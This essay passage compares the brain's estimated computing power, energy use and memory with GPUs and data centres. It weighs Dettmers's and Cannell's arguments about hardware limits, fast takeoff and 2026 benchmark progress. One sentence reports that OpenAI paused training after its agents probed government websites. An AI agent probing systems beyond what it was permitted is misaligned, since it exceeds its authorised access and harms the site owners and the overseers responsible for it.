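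When Fu and Dettmers debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they agreed on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Both thought AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, were already very useful. Fu said agents could help even with the low-level GPU code he writes for a living, if users managed them like interns. Dettmers said people should use agents or be left behind. A few days earlier, he had revealed that an AI model had written more than 95 per cent of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from thoughts he had dictated.

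He also reported spending more than 100 hours building a system of agents to handle his email. When he timed himself with and without it, he was faster working in Gmail by hand, because he still had to read and correct what the agents wrote.

### The forecast ten months later

Dettmers made his forecast in December 2025, so the one or two years of scaling he allowed will end between December 2026 and December 2027. He also suggested that Google's latest Gemini model at the time might mark the start of a plateau, but no plateau has appeared yet. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024 on its index, which combines the results of many tests of what models can do. From GPT-5 in August 2025 (150 points) to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (167), the gain was about 16 points a year.

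But spending has grown as Dettmers's rule predicts. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, a report by Tom's Hardware, puts the one-year increase in the four companies' investment at 77 per cent. This steep rise in spending produced a steady rise in the index. At that rate, spending would grow about 300-fold in ten years, to roughly twice the present output of the world economy. Its growth has to slow well before then, and progress will slow with it unless chips or software improve enough to compensate.

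How much this matters depends on the scale used to measure progress. METR, a research group that tests AI models, rates each model by the length of the tasks it completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured as the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 60-fold increase. (A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.) Epoch's index rose only from 126 to 150 between the same two models. The same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, so we cannot tell from the rule how much more useful the next improvement will be.

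A slowdown in the next year might also have nothing to do with hardware. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. If progress stalls during such pauses, it will be hard to tell whether Dettmers was right.

### Chips, data centres and the middle estimate

Dettmers expected machines to fall far short of the brain because he thought that the brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s leads to a very different comparison. The brain's figures in this table are for that estimate, and the ratios are simple arithmetic:

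| Quantity | Brain | Machine | Machine ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s (one H100) | 1 |
| Total computation | 10^24 FLOPs (30 years) | 5 × 10^26 FLOPs (largest published estimate for training a model) | 500 |
| Power | 20 watts | 946 megawatts (largest AI data centre) | 47 million |

The last machine is Colossus 2, which Epoch AI listed first in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Its power would run 47 million brains, but it can't match the computation of that many. Suppose the centre used only H100s and each took 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. It would then hold about 470,000 of them and perform 4.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough to match 470,000 brains. If the chips worked at 20 per cent of their capacity, it would match about 95,000. On these assumptions, the brain gets 100 to 500 times as much computation from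 each watt.

The result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, the same centre running at full speed matches 4,700 brains. If it performs 10^21, Dettmers's 2015 figure, the centre matches less than half of one brain, and thirty years of a brain's work takes about 2,000 times as much computation as the largest training run. Anyone who accepts that figure has good reason to call present hardware hopelessly inadequate, but it has weak support and makes the abilities of present models harder to explain.

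Mistral Large 4 can produce fluent language with a small fraction of the computation that a brain may perform. A person speaking 160 words a minute produces about 3.6 tokens a second. To keep up, the model would need 3.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about 1/2,800 of the middle estimate for a brain. This doesn't show that the model matches a brain, which also has to see, move and learn while it talks.

Memory is a tighter constraint than speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the strengths of 10^14 synapses take up 59 terabytes, as the measurements on rats suggest, storing them would require about 740 of these chips. A machine with as many weights as the brain has synapses could not fit on one chip, though a functional equivalent may need far less memory.

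### If the brain is already near the limit

Jacob Cannell, who runs a marketplace for rented GPUs, expects AGI but doubts that it will quickly leave people far behind. He argued in 2022 that the brain is already about as efficient as any ordinary computing device can be. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a 2023 LessWrong post, summarizes his claim as placing the brain roughly on a frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, where a device can improve in one respect only by getting worse in another.

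Landauer's limit seems to contradict Cannell, since neurons use at least 100,000 times more energy than the minimum for the information they handle. But he argues that no practical device of the usual kind could come close to that minimum. He begins with reliability. Random jostling changes a bit held in place by an energy E with a probability of about

e^(-E/kT)

A chip with 10^10 transistors that each switch 10^9 times a second makes 10^19 switches every second. To limit errors to one in 10^25 switches, or about one every 12 days, E has to be about 58kT. That is more than 80 times Landauer's limit of kT ln 2.

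The signals also have to travel. By Cannell's estimate, it takes about 10^-19 joules to send a bit reliably along one nanometre of wire. The brain has about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, or 10^18 nanometres. At an average of 10 bits a second, sending signals along them takes

10^18 × 10 × 10^-19 = 1 watt

Finally, a synapse has to multiply a signal by its weight, using charged particles that move partly at random. Averaging over more particles reduces the error only in proportion to the square root of their number, so each additional bit of precision requires four times as many. Eight bits require 4^8, or about 65,000 particles. At about 0.1 electronvolts per particle, each multiplication uses about 10^-15 joules, so 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second use between 0.1 and 1 watt.

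The total is one or two watts, about a tenth of what a brain uses. Cannell concludes that evolution left little room for improvement. He thinks today's GPUs are also within a factor of ten to a hundred of their practical limits.

The calculation for synapses depends heavily on the assumed precision. Bartol and colleagues estimated that a synapse holds 4.7 bits, but Cannell uses 8, partly because artificial networks need more precision to learn than to run. Using 4.7 bits reduces the number of particles to about 700 and the energy almost a hundredfold.

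### What Cannell's argument would limit

Cannell is arguing against a scenario, described by Yudkowsky and others, in which a machine slightly smarter than people redesigns itself and becomes millions of times more capable within days. Without enormous amounts of new hardware, the machine would have to become enormously more efficient, which it can't do if brains and chips are both near their limits. Cannell gives the example of a superintelligence equivalent to ten billion brains. If matching one brain takes ten GPUs and 10 kilowatts, the whole machine needs 100 terawatts, about five times as much power as humanity uses.

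He also denies that a machine could think much faster than people merely because its chips run at a billion cycles a second. A network the size of a brain needs about 1,000 GPUs to hold its weights. Those GPUs could run 1,000 copies of the network at the speed of a brain, but they could not run one copy 1,000 times faster, because so much of their work is moving the weights around.

None of this counts against a human-level machine. By the same calculation, each copy would need only about a kilowatt, and Cannell thought the world could power billions of them. He wrote that people could train such a network in about a month for roughly a million dollars, if they knew what is still unknown about how the brain works.

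### Objections to the physics

In 2023 a LessWrong user offered money to anyone who could check Cannell's argument, and the energy needed for wires caused the most trouble. Cannell had treated a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each of which needs enough energy to hold a bit reliably. A commenter whose field is nanoelectronics called this model unphysical, because electrons in a metal don't pass a signal along from tile to tile. What a wire loses in a normal chip is mainly the energy needed to charge it,

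E = ½CV²

where C is its capacitance and V the voltage. Cannell answered that this formula gives nearly the same result as his tiles. He was right for ordinary chips. A typical wire has a capacitance of about 1.3 × 10^-10 farads a metre, so at one volt it takes 6.5 × 10^-20 joules to charge each nanometre. But at a tenth of a volt it takes a hundred times less, so 10^-19 joules is a fair description of present engineering and not a law of nature.

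Another commenter tested the figure against a network cable. A standard type carries 10 billion bits a second in each direction over 100 metres and uses 2 to 5 watts at each end. Even at 5 watts, it uses 5 × 10^-21 joules per bit per nanometre, about a twentieth of Cannell's estimate.

Some designs also fall outside Cannell's limits. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* notes that he meant them only for "nonexotic computing architectures". A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use much less energy, but nobody knows how to build a practical one. Among the *Comments on: Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), a reader named Dirk Bruere similarly objects that Dettmers says nothing about memristors, components that store a number in their electrical resistance. When a voltage is applied to a memristor, the current gives the product of the voltage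 and the stored number, so the chip doesn't have to fetch the number from a distant memory. Memristors are noisy, though, and have yet to replace GPUs for large models.

### Building a larger machine

Other critics thought the physics hardly mattered. A reader of the prize post suspected that some of Cannell's figures for wires were wrong but did not think it was worth the time to check. The reader imagined a machine that matched a brain but used 1,000 times as much power, or 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, running it day and night would cost about $17,500 a year in electricity, which is less than many people earn in a year of 40-hour weeks.

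The owner of a machine that uses energy less efficiently than a brain can give it the output of a whole power station, whereas the brain had to evolve to fit inside a skull and run on what a person could find to eat. Aeroplanes have a similar advantage over birds. A bird may fly further on a given amount of energy, but an airliner carries tons of fuel and crosses the Atlantic in an afternoon.

Efficiency also depends on the task. A brain may be close to the best possible device for seeing or walking, but people need minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, while a pocket calculator does it at once on power from a small solar cell.

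Cannell accepts that people can build larger machines, but points out that this takes time because someone has to manufacture the chips and build the power stations. A new machine could not do that overnight. His argument is therefore more useful for judging how fast machines could surpass us than how far they could eventually go. It also doesn't support the idea of a near-omniscient machine, since even a computer the size of a factory would need evidence.

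### What machines could do by October 2026

The systems that have made the most progress are neural networks that learned from text, images and practice, not simulations of a body or a brain. They run on the kinds of chips that Dettmers and Cannell describe.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software it uses to compare models, and 99.9 per cent with software that includes OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. The 62.7 per cent score is the fairer one to compare with other models' scores. The gap between the two shows how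 much the software around a model can add, as Dettmers had found with his small model.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one that no AI had solved before.

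METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. METR warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. A 50 per cent success rate is far below what most employers would accept, and the tasks are tidier than most jobs.

People disagree about whether all this amounts to general intelligence. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the field, disputed that it is. LeCun still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The critics' objections about judgement and independence are harder to answer than those about test scores. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended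 AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. If the middle estimate for the brain is roughly right, the agents probably did not fail for lack of computing speed.
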